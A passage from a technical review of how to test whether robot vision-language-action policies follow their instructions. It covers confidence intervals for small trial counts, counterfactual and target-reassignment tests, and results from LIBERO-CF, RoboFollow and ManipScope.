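One model in the towel test followed the instruction in 100% of its successful episodes, but only one episode succeeded. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests on real robots often use only 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid.

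Suppose a policy makes no wrong choice in 20 independent rollouts. If its true rate of wrong choices is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A policy that chooses the wrong target almost 14% of the time would still make no wrong choices in one test out of 20, so the evaluator can rule out only rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. (A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, reaches 16.8%.) For larger numbers of rollouts, 3 divided by the number of rollouts closely approximates the one-sided limit.

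The last column below gives exact two-sided 95% intervals for policies that chose wrongly in a tenth of their rollouts.

| Rollouts | Upper limit after no wrong choices | Interval after 10% wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

In the mango-and-potato setting in *Veo-Act*, 14 passes in 30 trials give a confidence interval of about 28% to 66% for the pass rate. The drop from 29 passes without the distractor is still far too large to attribute to chance.

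A score that excludes some rollouts needs more rollouts in total. If a robot completes any task, right or wrong, in only 8 of 20 rollouts, MESA's ratio is computed from those 8 alone. Even if the robot completed the right task in all 8, the upper confidence limit on the share of completed tasks that are wrong would be 31%.

These intervals describe only the scenes in the test, so repeating the same few scenes doesn't solve the problem either. For example, INT-ACT's distractor average depended heavily on whether one of the six tasks involved orange juice. We would learn little about a seventh task from another thousand rollouts of those six.

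Deciding which of two policies is better can take fewer rollouts than measuring either one precisely. Snyder and colleagues developed a test called N-SCORE that the evaluator can check after every pair of rollouts and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Each rollout gets a score between 0 and 1. The evidence X that the new policy is better starts at 1, and after each pair the evaluator multiplies it by

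1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so X has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm can therefore stop and declare the new policy better once X reaches 20, however often they have looked.

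With ξ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough. If the evaluator scores only success or failure, a pair in which both policies fail leaves X unchanged. But if the evaluator gives partial credit, and the new policy gets 70% of the way and the old one 30%, X is multiplied by 1.2. On data that included more than 4,500 rollouts on real robots, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that use only success and failure.

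Partial credit can also mix up the choice of target with its execution. If choosing the right object earns half a point and completing the task earns a full one, a policy that always grips the right bowl but drops it averages 0.5. A policy that puts the right bowl on the plate half of the time and the wrong bowl there the other half also averages 0.5. To find out which policy chooses better, the evaluator would have to run the test on a score for the choice alone.

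## Tests that change the instruction or the layout

Scoring the choice of target separately reveals little if the scene offers no real choice, as in the kitchen where every demonstration moved the black bowl. *LangForce* puts this as an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the scene v. I(ℓ; a | v) is how much of that uncertainty knowing the robot's actions a would remove. When the scene alone determines the task, both quantities are zero, so success in such a scene can't show that the policy used the instruction.

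To find out whether a model is pursuing the wrong object or goal, an evaluator has to change something that the demonstrations kept fixed. Many of the tests below modify LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects shifted so slightly that people can hardly see the difference. Leading VLAs succeed in over 90% of rollouts on this standard test.

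### Removing the instruction

*LangForce* reports training and testing a VLA without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. With 50 rollouts per task, chance alone could produce this gap.

*When Vision Overrides Language* tested policies that had been trained with instructions, blanking the instruction only at test time. This shows how much a particular policy depends on instructions, whereas training without them shows how much of a benchmark a policy can do from images alone. The table gives success rates on LIBERO for both methods. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of an open-source VLA. With instructions, all of these policies succeeded in at least 85% of rollouts in every suite.

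| Suite | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, blanked | π0, blanked | π0.5, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 83.2% | 28.0% | 68.2% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.2% | 26.8% | 56.6% |
| Long | 86.0% | 85.0% | 15.6% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 10.2% |

In the first three suites, nearly every scene is paired with a single task. In Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that picked a task at random would succeed 10% of the time. Most of these policies succeeded about that often.

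The results for π0 are harder to interpret. The policy trained without instructions shows that the images contain enough information for three of the suites, so a lack of information doesn't explain π0's failure there. π0 may rely on the instruction more than the others do, or the empty instruction may have disrupted it because it was unlike the training data. Success without an instruction is therefore good evidence that a policy wasn't using it, but failure is weaker evidence that it was.

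Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. They too found almost no change in performance on Object, but they report a significant drop only on Long. This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, where performance collapsed on Goal.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with nonsense such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, along nearly the same path as before. This example fits the numbers above, though it is not a measured rate.

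### Why rewording is a weak test

Fei and colleagues also had a language model rewrite LIBERO's instructions. Some became longer and chattier, some described an object instead of naming it, and some needed more reasoning. Across ten models, success fell by 25 percentage points on average. It fell by 62 points when the camera was moved and by 60 when the arm's starting pose was changed. Of the seven kinds of change they tried, only new backgrounds reduced success less than new wording.

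Rewording an instruction leaves the correct behaviour unchanged, so a policy that ignores instructions would perform just as well. Stable performance under rewording therefore doesn't show that a VLA uses the instruction.

Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for the small drop: the models understand language well, they pick out a few keywords, or they mostly ignore the instruction. The researchers thought the keyword explanation unlikely, because replacing an object's name with a description reduced success only slightly. To decide between the other two, they asked the robot for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task.

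Two models appear in both this study and Fang and colleagues' work, which allows a direct comparison. The last row comes from LIBERO-CF (described below), a test in which the instruction names a new target.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Success lost with reworded instructions | 15.6 points | 33.2 points |
| Success with no instruction | 69.1% | 18.5% |
| Rollouts in which the gripper touched the new target | 4.7% | 28.8% |

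OpenVLA-OFT lost less performance under rewording (first row), but the other two rows suggest that this is because the wording had little effect on its actions. Two models can't establish a general rule, but they show that a small loss under rewording is not enough evidence of robustness without a second test.

### Removing the object

Researchers can also keep the instruction and remove the object it names. Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle of salad dressing from the scene, then asked the robot for it. The arm reached to the bottle's usual position and closed its empty gripper. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the scene instead, the robot picked up the soup.

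The first result is good evidence that the arm was moving to a memorized location. The second is more ambiguous. Neither scene contained any salad dressing, so the robot could not carry out the instruction, and none of its demonstrations showed what to do in that case. We therefore can't infer from its grabbing the soup which object the policy would have chosen if the dressing had also been on the table.

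### Naming a different object

A *counterfactual instruction* is a different, feasible instruction given in an otherwise identical scene. Since the correct behaviour changes and the images don't, a policy can succeed only by using the instruction.

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF from 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scene layouts. Some name an object that had only been part of the background, some name a different object or require several steps, and 15 involve objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For every rollout, the evaluators recorded whether the gripper touched the new target and whether the robot completed the new task. They recorded the same for the old task, which the robot had not been told to do.

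| Model | Touched new target | Completed new task | Touched old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The columns for the old task make this much stronger evidence than a low success rate. A robot might fail a new task because it has never learned to grasp the object. But π0.5 completed the old task in 61% of rollouts, which is a clear wrong-goal failure. (The two touching rates can add up to more than 100%, because a gripper can touch both objects.)

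When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the 15 scenes with background objects, the average rate of touching the new target rose from 39% to 64%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. Scenes with fewer objects are easier, so part of the increase may be unrelated to the policies' tendency to pursue the old target. Still, the policies could evidently do many of these tasks once the old target was gone.

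Old and new targets can also differ in how easy they are to see and grip. An evaluator can control for this by making each candidate the target in turn, as the next section describes.

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that works while the robot is running, called *counterfactual action guidance*. The policy predicts one action chunk from the images alone, a₀, and another from the images and the instruction, a₁. The robot then executes

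a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω amplifies the instruction's effect. Suppose the gripper would move 4 cm left, towards the familiar bowl, with the images alone, and 1 cm left with the instruction added. The instruction has shifted the movement 3 cm to the right, but the gripper still moves the wrong way. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 4.5 cm and the gripper moves 0.5 cm to the right. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate. Fang and colleagues used ω = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT.

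The prediction a₀ can come from the same policy with its instruction blanked, or from a second model trained without instructions. On LIBERO-CF, blanking the instruction raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the new target from 31% to 41%, and using the second model raised it to 46%. With the second model, π0.5 completed the new task 22% of the time, up from 13%, and the old task 36% of the time, down from 61%, so even with guidance it did the old task more often. Guidance also makes each prediction take about 1.6 times as long, and the second model nearly doubles the memory needed.

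A few more demonstrations may be a more efficient solution. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one of each and 22 with two. With guidance, the totals were 8, 20 and 30.

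### Moving the objects

When the layout is fixed, a policy can take a subtler shortcut by using the instruction to pick a location instead of an object. Zhou and colleagues tested this by moving the target while keeping the instruction the same. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the target had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded at around 0.4. Even after small shifts, the arm often headed for the target's old position. Fei and colleagues similarly found that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected several models, but moving the target caused large drops in performance.

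Success rates alone don't show why a policy failed in these tests, because an object in an unfamiliar position is also harder to reach. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) addressed this in a simulated picking task by retraining the policies on varied positions, so that a change of position was no longer unfamiliar, and by scoring reaching and grasping separately from success.

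Their table held an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and the instruction was always to grasp one of them. In the easier versions, each object stayed within its own region, and the regions grew from one version to the next. In the hardest, objects could be anywhere on the table. In another experiment, each object appeared in three of five small regions during training. The evaluators then tested the policy with each object in those three regions and in the two where it had not appeared. "Reached" means that the gripper finished within 5 cm of the named object. Each result is for SmolVLA over 100 episodes.

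| Object positions | Success | Grasped anything | Reached named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Three regions per object, familiar pairings | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Three regions per object, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

The fall from 90% to 37% is mostly an execution problem, since the gripper still ended up beside the right object 93% of the time. But each object was always in its own region of the table, so the model could have linked the word "apple" to that region rather than to the fruit.

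The new pairings separate these two meanings. A policy that ignored the instruction and went to one of the five regions at random would have reached the named object about 20% of the time. SmolVLA did so only 2% of the time, so it can't simply have been ignoring the instruction. It seems to have learned which regions each word went with, and therefore almost never went where the object was.

Emukpere and colleagues also interpret the collapse with fully random positions as a failure to choose the right object, because success rose to 15% when only one object was on the table. This evidence is less convincing. The gripper ended within 5 cm of that single object in only 38% of episodes, so the policy was bad at reaching for objects in varied positions. It grasped an object in 24% of episodes with one on the table but in only 4% with two, a drop that choosing at random between them would not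 cause. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no difference to SmolVLA and little to π0.5, which went from 4% to 6%.

### Training scenes that require the instruction

Most of these tests examine policies that could do well in training without using the instruction, and show that they did. A natural objection is that the training data gave these policies no reason to use it. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the instruction necessary in training as well as in testing.

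They measure how necessary it is with *scene entropy*, the average uncertainty about the task T that remains once we know the starting scene S:

H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that show task t. Paraphrases of an instruction count as one task, and small random shifts in object positions don't make a new scene. If every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with K tasks contributes log₂ K bits, weighted by that scene's share of the tasks.

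RoboFollow has 75 training tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, in six starting scenes. Four scenes have 16 tasks, one has 7 and one has 4. So

H(T | S) = (64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4
= 3.41 + 0.26 + 0.11 = 3.78 bits

This is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, the same calculation gives 0 bits each for Spatial and Object, 3.32 for Goal and 0.20 for Long, an average of 0.88. Scene entropy also generalizes the log₂ k limit on what an ideal instruction-blind policy loses per episode. Such a policy could therefore lose more than four times as much in RoboFollow as in LIBERO, though LIBERO's Goal suite alone comes close to RoboFollow.

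The tasks take place in a simulator with a two-armed robot and fall into four families. They involve spatial relations ("the block to the right of the red ball"), properties such as colour and size, constraints on the path or final orientation, and simple logic such as "if A, do B, otherwise C". Each family has four test levels:

- **L0** repeats the training conditions.
- **L1** keeps the instruction but changes the layout, usually by swapping objects. If the red and green balls trade places, "the block to the right of the red ball" is a different block.
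- **L2** keeps the layout but uses a new combination of familiar words. "The block to the left of the red cylinder" may be a block that the robot has often picked up under another description.
- **L3** changes both.

The robot has practised all the movements that the tests require, so a failure can't come from needing an entirely new action.

The evaluators divide each task into up to three stages, such as approaching an object, moving it as instructed and finishing. At each stage, the robot earns credit towards an *intent score* for attempting the right thing and towards an *execution score* for completing it. The finishing stage is worth 20%, and the robot loses credit there if it continues with actions nobody requested. A separate completion rate measures the share of tasks finished.

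### What happened when the objects traded places

Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on all 75 tasks. The table gives intent scores on spatial relations for five of them, and for π0.5 with a blank instruction. Motus, like Fast-WAM, is a world action model.

| Policy | L0: as in training | L1: new layout | L2: new instruction | L3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
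| π0 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0% | 8.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% |
| Motus | 73.4% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 29.8% |
| Fast-WAM | 83.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 41.9% |
| π0.5, no instruction | 16.0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 17.4% |

The training design worked as intended. Without an instruction, π0.5 fell from 99.1% to 16.0% in familiar scenes, so its actions depended on the instruction. But when the objects were swapped, π0 fell from 98.2% to 0.0%, and six of the nine policies scored zero. Execution scores were close to intent scores for most of the policies, so poor motor control doesn't explain the drop.

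The most likely explanation is the same as for SmolVLA's new pairings. The training layout was always the same apart from shifts of 1 or 2 cm, so the block to the right of the red ball was always in nearly the same place. A policy could fit the demonstrations equally well by learning what "to the right of the red ball" means or by memorizing a movement for each of the 16 instructions. High scene entropy forces a policy to distinguish the instructions, which it can do without learning what they mean.

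The models handled the swaps better when the task depended on colour or shape. In the scene about object properties, π0 and π0.5 both still scored 77.5% on L1, perhaps because moving an object changes its position relative to its neighbours but not its colour or shape. They scored lower in that scene on new combinations of words, at 36.3% and 32.4%.

Intent scores include partial credit, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that a policy followed the instruction 30% of the time. When the instruction described a familiar path in new words, such as "pass over the green slab" instead of "avoid passing over the red slab", eight of the nine policies had intent scores between 24% and 33%, but none completed more than 2% of these tasks. They probably earned this credit by picking up the right object before taking the wrong route.

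A small trial on a real robot had a similar result. π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training data and in 6 of 40 attempts at new ones. All six successes came from two of the eight new instructions, "pick up the blue cube" and "pick up the larger blue object". The tasks in the two sets weren't matched for difficulty, so the size of the gap means little.

### Remedies that disagree with each other

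*LangForce* is also the name of a training method meant to stop policies from ignoring language. It adds 64 learned tokens to the VLA, and only these pass information to the part of the network that produces movements. The model reads its input in order. In one pass the tokens come before the instruction, so they can depend only on the images, and in another they come after it and can depend on both. The method aims to increase

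log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

which is how much easier it becomes to guess the instruction once we know the action as well as the scene. With two equally likely bowls, a clear reach for one of them raises the probability of the correct guess from one half to nearly 1, a gain of about one bit. A movement that would be the same under both instructions gains nothing. At run time, the robot uses only the pass that includes the instruction.

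The method's results in its own evaluation differ greatly from its results in RoboFollow. Both evaluations compare it with the same basic design, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL combined with GR00T's action network, but different teams did the training. The RoboFollow policies in this comparison were trained only on the 16 tasks about object properties.

| Test | Basic design | With LangForce |
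|---|---|---|
| Success, four simulated tabletop tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Success, 24 simulated household tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Success, picking one of four vegetables, real robot | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| RoboFollow intent, L0 | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| RoboFollow intent, L1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| RoboFollow intent, L2 | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| RoboFollow intent, L3 | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Results on LIBERO-PRO help explain the conflict. According to *APT*, when the instruction named a different object, LangForce succeeded in 21% of rollouts on average and π0.5 in 1%. When the objects swapped positions and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in 7% and π0.5 in 21%.

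This is roughly what we should expect, because the objective rewards a strong link between words and movements whether or not the movements are directed at the right object. The objective can help a policy that has been ignoring its instructions, but RoboFollow's training scenes already prevent that. The remaining problem is identifying what the words refer to. Guo and colleagues give a similar explanation. *APT* suggests that the stronger dependence on language also suppresses the visual cues needed to adapt to a new layout.

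*APT*'s own method first trains the action network on images alone, then adds instructions. Its best version averaged 27% success with swapped positions and 28% with changed targets, so it avoided the trade-off but still failed in most rollouts.

Studies disagree in a similar way about guidance at run time. Guo and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance, which inspired Fang and colleagues' method, to π0.5. With ω = 1.5, the model's intent score fell from 93.6% to 43.6% even under training conditions. In LIBERO, the images alone suggest one familiar task, so guidance has a specific habit to push the model away from. In RoboFollow, the images fit 16 tasks, and Guo and colleagues argue that the model's prediction without an instruction is then little more than a guess, which adds noise to the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction. If so, guidance works best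 in scenes where the training data made the instruction unnecessary.

They also tested whether the policies fail because they recognise too little. After fine-tuning on robot data, the vision-language model inside π0.5 correctly answered only 3 of 20 questions about the scene, such as the colour of the rightmost cube. Qwen3-VL answered 19 correctly before any robot training, yet the policy built on it scored 6.3% on L1, compared with 75.7% for π0.5. This shows that a vision-language model's ability to answer such questions isn't enough to make the policy succeed. It doesn't show that better vision is useless, because the two policies also differ in other ways. Mixing question answering into the robot training didn't help either.

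More training of the same kind had limited effects. Doubling the demonstrations per task improved all of π0.5's intent scores but left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 points. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised L3 from 41.5% to 53.0% and hardly changed L2. Guo and colleagues did not vary the layouts in training, though their L1 results make that the most obvious change to try.

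More diverse data may help. Guo and colleagues note that the developers of π0.7, a newer model in the same series, report better instruction following from more diverse data and richer context. This is consistent with the finding that 100,000 picking demonstrations didn't help SmolVLA, since those were more examples of one narrow task. A later section covers another option, which is to train on a signal inside the network that marks the target.

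### Changes that these tests leave out

The taxonomy by Gao and colleagues lists 22 kinds of change, sorted by whether they affect the images, the instruction, the required behaviour or some combination. The tests above mostly cover new wording, new targets and new positions. They largely leave out instructions about how to do a task (such as "slowly"), hidden properties such as an object's weight, and changes of the robot's hand.

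In Gao and colleagues' trials on a real robot, a policy's score on one purely visual change, such as a new background or camera angle, tended to predict its score on others, with an average correlation across models of 0.84. For changes that affect only the wording, the average correlation was −0.07. A policy that copes with synonyms may still fail to understand "the orange object", so an evaluator has to test each kind of wording change separately. The correlations come from only a few models.

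The taxonomy also focuses on single changes to short tasks. In *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should instead make a task progressively harder, much as researchers test language models on longer and longer sequences. They found that policies that seemed to handle distractors and similar changes failed these tests. In a small example of the same difficulty, Zhou and colleagues' policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two.

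## Ruling out other explanations of a wrong choice

Suppose we ask a robot for the block on the plate, and it picks up the block next to the plate. It may have ignored the instruction. But perhaps it never learned to lift a block off a plate, the scene was too unfamiliar, or the gripper just bumped the other block on its way.

Li and colleagues test these explanations one at a time in ManipScope, a set of 48 simulated scenes for a two-armed robot. They evaluate twelve policies, both VLAs and world action models, trained on demonstrations from RoboTwin 2.0, an existing collection of 50 simulated tasks. The ManipScope scenes reuse RoboTwin's objects and skills but involve new requests and provide no demonstrations. Each policy runs 100 episodes per scene. The diagnosis focuses on eleven scenes where the robot must pick one of several candidates.

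### What counts as choosing an object

The simplest record of a choice is *first contact*, when the gripper first presses on a candidate with at least 0.1 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a ten-gram object. A stricter record is the first candidate to move at least 5 cm. The strictest is a *grasp*, which requires both fingers of one gripper to touch the object while partly closed, for at least three consecutive samples, and the object to move at least 2 cm with the gripper. If there is no grasp, Li and colleagues call the event a push if the object moved at least 5 cm and a brush if it moved less.

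These rules disagree because each misjudges some episodes. In a separate set of 315 episodes, 21 succeeded even though the robot first touched a wrong object. In 15 of the 21, that object moved less than 5 cm, so the gripper had probably just brushed it. The displacement rule ignores such touches, but it also records nothing when a robot presses a bell, because the bell doesn't move. The contact rule can miss bell presses too. In 26 of 35 episodes, the robot succeeded at pressing the right bell without registering any force on it, because the success rule checks only the gripper's position. Counting these episodes as wrong choices would lower the robots' score for choosing the right category of object from 80% to 53%.

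The main evaluation recorded how far each object moved but not the order. In 84.6% of the 9,587 failures across 13,200 episodes, the robot moved a distractor at least 5 cm. It moved only a distractor in 38.4% of failures, which is fairly clear evidence of a wrong choice. In another 46.1%, it moved both a distractor and the target, so in some of these cases it may have chosen correctly and then moved the distractor by accident.

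Li and colleagues therefore reran 2,400 episodes with the gripper records switched on. The robot had grasped a wrong object in 83% of the failures and in 5.8% of the successes, so most failures were not accidental knocks. (A success can include a wrong grasp because the robot has two arms. One can carry off the wrong bottle while the other lifts the right one, and the success rules of two scenes allow this.)

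### One starting state, several instructions

A wrong grasp under a single instruction still doesn't show that the instruction made no difference. *Target reassignment* checks this by resetting the simulator to exactly the same starting state k times, where k is the number of candidates, and naming a different candidate each time. With three blocks, the instructions are "Pick up the red block" and the same for green and blue. The evaluator records the first candidate to move 5 cm in each run. A state counts only if the robot followed all k instructions:

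P = (1/S) × Σ c(s, 1) × c(s, 2) × … × c(s, k)

In this formula for *all-k correctness*, S is the number of starting states, the sum runs over all of them, and c(s, j) is 1 if the robot, starting from state s, moved the right candidate first under instruction j and 0 otherwise.

The multiplication matters because averages can't distinguish a policy that always makes the same choice from one that guesses. A policy that always takes the red block follows one instruction in three, and so does one that picks at random, but the first policy's all-k correctness is 0. In a scene where every instruction named the red block, that policy would score 100%.

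Random choice has a small but predictable all-k correctness. If a policy ignores the instruction and picks uniformly among k candidates, afresh in each run, it is right with probability 1/k. The runs are independent, so the probability of being right in all of them is

(1/k) × (1/k) × … × (1/k) = (1/k)^k

That is 25% for two candidates, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four. Li and colleagues used six scenes with two candidates, three with three and one with four, so the average is

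(6 × 25% + 3 × 3.70% + 0.39%) / 10 = 16.15%

which matches the 16% they report. The probability that random choices land on the same object in every run is k times larger, because any of the k objects will do. Averaged over the ten scenes, it comes to 33%.

The table shows the results for ten starting states per scene. The pooled row excludes two of the twelve policies, for reasons given below. G0.5 and π0.5 are VLAs, and Motus is a world action model.

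| | Followed every instruction | Same object every time | Moved nothing | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten policies, pooled | 3.9% | 68% | 5% | 23% |
| LingBot-VA | 17% | 50% | 2% | 31% |
| StarVLA | 9% | 52% | 8% | 31% |
| π0.5 | 8% | 56% | 2% | 34% |
| Motus | 2% | 72% | 4% | 22% |
| G0.5 | 1% | 64% | 6% | 29% |
| GPT-6 agent | 88% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Random choice | 16% | 33% | 0% | 50% |

The pooled result of 39 states in 1,000 is well below chance. A policy with a fixed favourite can never follow all k instructions, so a score below chance is a sign of habit, which the second column confirms, rather than evidence that the policies understood the instructions and did something else. The 1,000 results are not independent, because all ten policies started from the same 100 states. Twenty of the 39 also came from one scene, with red, green and blue blocks.

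Across all 48 scenes, G0.5 had the highest success rate of the twelve policies (40.4%), but it followed every instruction on only one state in 100.

The favourites also explain some puzzling success rates. When the instruction named the smaller of two blocks, the ten policies moved it first in 89 of 100 runs. When it named the larger, they moved that one first in 8. They moved the block next to the plate first in 99 of the 100 runs that asked for it, and the block on the plate first in 2 of the runs that asked for that one. In the main evaluation, where each scene always has the same request, average success was 77.0% in the scene that asks for the smaller block and 1.2% in the scene that asks for the block on the plate. From those two averages alone, a reader would probably conclude that the policies understand size but not "on the plate".

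All-k correctness can be low even when a policy is good. A policy with an independent 80% chance of following each instruction would pass 64% of states with two candidates and 51% of states with three. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of individual instructions followed.

### Solvable requests, familiar scenes and missing skills

A score near zero could also mean that the test is unfair, for instance because the instructions are ambiguous or the objects are out of reach. A *positive control* checks for this by giving the same test to a system that should pass. The control here was an agent built on the language model GPT-6 Astra, which uses camera images and moves the grippers by sending commands to a motion controller. It followed every instruction on 44 of 50 states and moved the right object first in 118 of 125 runs.

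The requests are therefore solvable. The control doesn't show that the policies had an equal chance, because the agent also gets feedback about contacts and can think between movements. In the wider evaluation, the agent averaged about 12 minutes per episode.

Next, to remove the change of scene as a possible explanation, Li and colleagues kept the scenes from two of RoboTwin's own tasks and changed only the instruction, to "Pick up the blue block." In the original tasks, the robot has to stack a red, a green and a blue block or put them in order. Li and colleagues tested six policies whose success on these tasks agreed with published figures. Five never moved the blue block first in 100 runs, and moved the red one first in 99. In the ordering task, four of these five usually went on to complete the original arrangement without being told to.

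A third task has three blocks that differ only in size. When asked for the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. RoboTwin scatters the blocks over a 56 by 13 cm area in all three tasks, so a memorised location can't explain these results, although it might explain similar ones in LIBERO.

This control uses a familiar scene, but the request is still unfamiliar because the training instructions for these tasks only describe the whole arrangement in different words. The sixth policy, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs, which suggests that the unfamiliar request was not the obstacle for every policy.

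The remaining explanation is that the policies lack the necessary skills. To test this, Li and colleagues ran them on ten RoboTwin tasks that use the skills needed in the reassignment scenes, with the original instructions. Nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of these tasks in 70% or more of episodes. Most of these rates are rough because they come from ten episodes each, but the policies failed far less often than they did under reassignment.

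They also recalculated all-k correctness without the six combinations of policy and scene in which the policy succeeded less than 30% of the time on a linked task. The score should have risen if clumsiness had been hiding correct choices, but it fell from 3.9% to 3.1%. The two totals (39 of 1,000 states and 29 of 940) imply that the excluded combinations followed every instruction on 10 of 60 states, far more often than the rest. Four of the six involve π0.5, the least skilled of the ten policies on the linked tasks but one of the better ones at choosing.

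The pooled results exclude two policies because of the same check. The version of π0 in this study completed only 2 of 140 episodes on the linked tasks, so its failures are little evidence of what it chose to pursue. X-VLA had been trained to respond to short task names rather than sentences. On the colour-ordering task, it succeeded in 28 of 30 episodes when given the task name and 9 of 30 when given an ordinary instruction. Both policies scored 0 in 100 under target reassignment, so without this check they would have looked like the clearest cases of ignoring the instruction.

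### Where the favourites come from

RoboTwin's demonstrations come from a scripted program that always handles the red block first in the colour tasks and the smallest block first in the size task. In all three tasks, the policies favour the block that the program handles first. Li and colleagues recorded this prediction for the size task before seeing any of its results, although the policies had already favoured small blocks in their other scenes.

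This account is plausible but unproven. The smallest block may also be the easiest to grasp, and Li and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to retrain a policy on demonstrations in a different order.

Nor do the demonstrations force a policy into the habit. In the scene with three colours, where random choice would pass 3.7% of states, LingBot-VA followed all three instructions on 10 of 10 states and π0.5 on 6 of 10. Both report the same RoboTwin training data as most of the policies that failed. Even LingBot-VA seems to be less reliable in familiar scenes. On the two colour tasks from its training data, it moved the blue block first in only 6 of 20 runs that asked for it. (Li and colleagues leave it out of their conclusions about those tasks because it fell slightly short of its published success rate on one of them.)

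Closely related models also behave differently on *LIBERO*. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gave policies the instruction for a different task in LIBERO's Object suite and counted how often they completed the scene's original task anyway. OpenVLA-OFT did so in 96.4% of rollouts, and the base version of OpenVLA in 1.2%. The 1.2% figure shows that the instruction affected OpenVLA's behaviour, but not that OpenVLA followed it, because the model could have failed the original task without doing the new one.

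Li and colleagues separate these two things using only the first 16 movement commands. They compared a run where the instruction is for the red block with one where the red and blue blocks have swapped places and the instruction is for the blue block. The requested block is in the same spot both times, so a policy that heads for the named colour should start with the same movement. Only LingBot-VA did. Its movements differed by 0.039 radians on average, the same as between two repeats of an identical run. π0.5's movements matched only partly.

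For most of the other policies, changing the colour word in an unchanged scene altered the first movement by at least about three times the difference between repeats, but the change was unrelated to the named block's position. For Motus and two other policies, changing the word made no measurable difference to the first movement.

### Letting another system choose the target

If the policies can grasp objects but choose the wrong ones, they should do better when another system chooses for them. Li and colleagues tried this with the VLA DM0.5 in three scenes where it had never followed every instruction. The GPT-6 agent read the instruction and moved an open gripper to the right object without grasping it. DM0.5 then took over with the original instruction.

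| Scene | All instructions followed, DM0.5 alone | With the agent choosing | Success, DM0.5 alone | With the agent choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green or blue block | 0 of 10 states | 7 of 10 | 12 of 30 episodes | 27 of 30 |
| "Not red" or "not blue" | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
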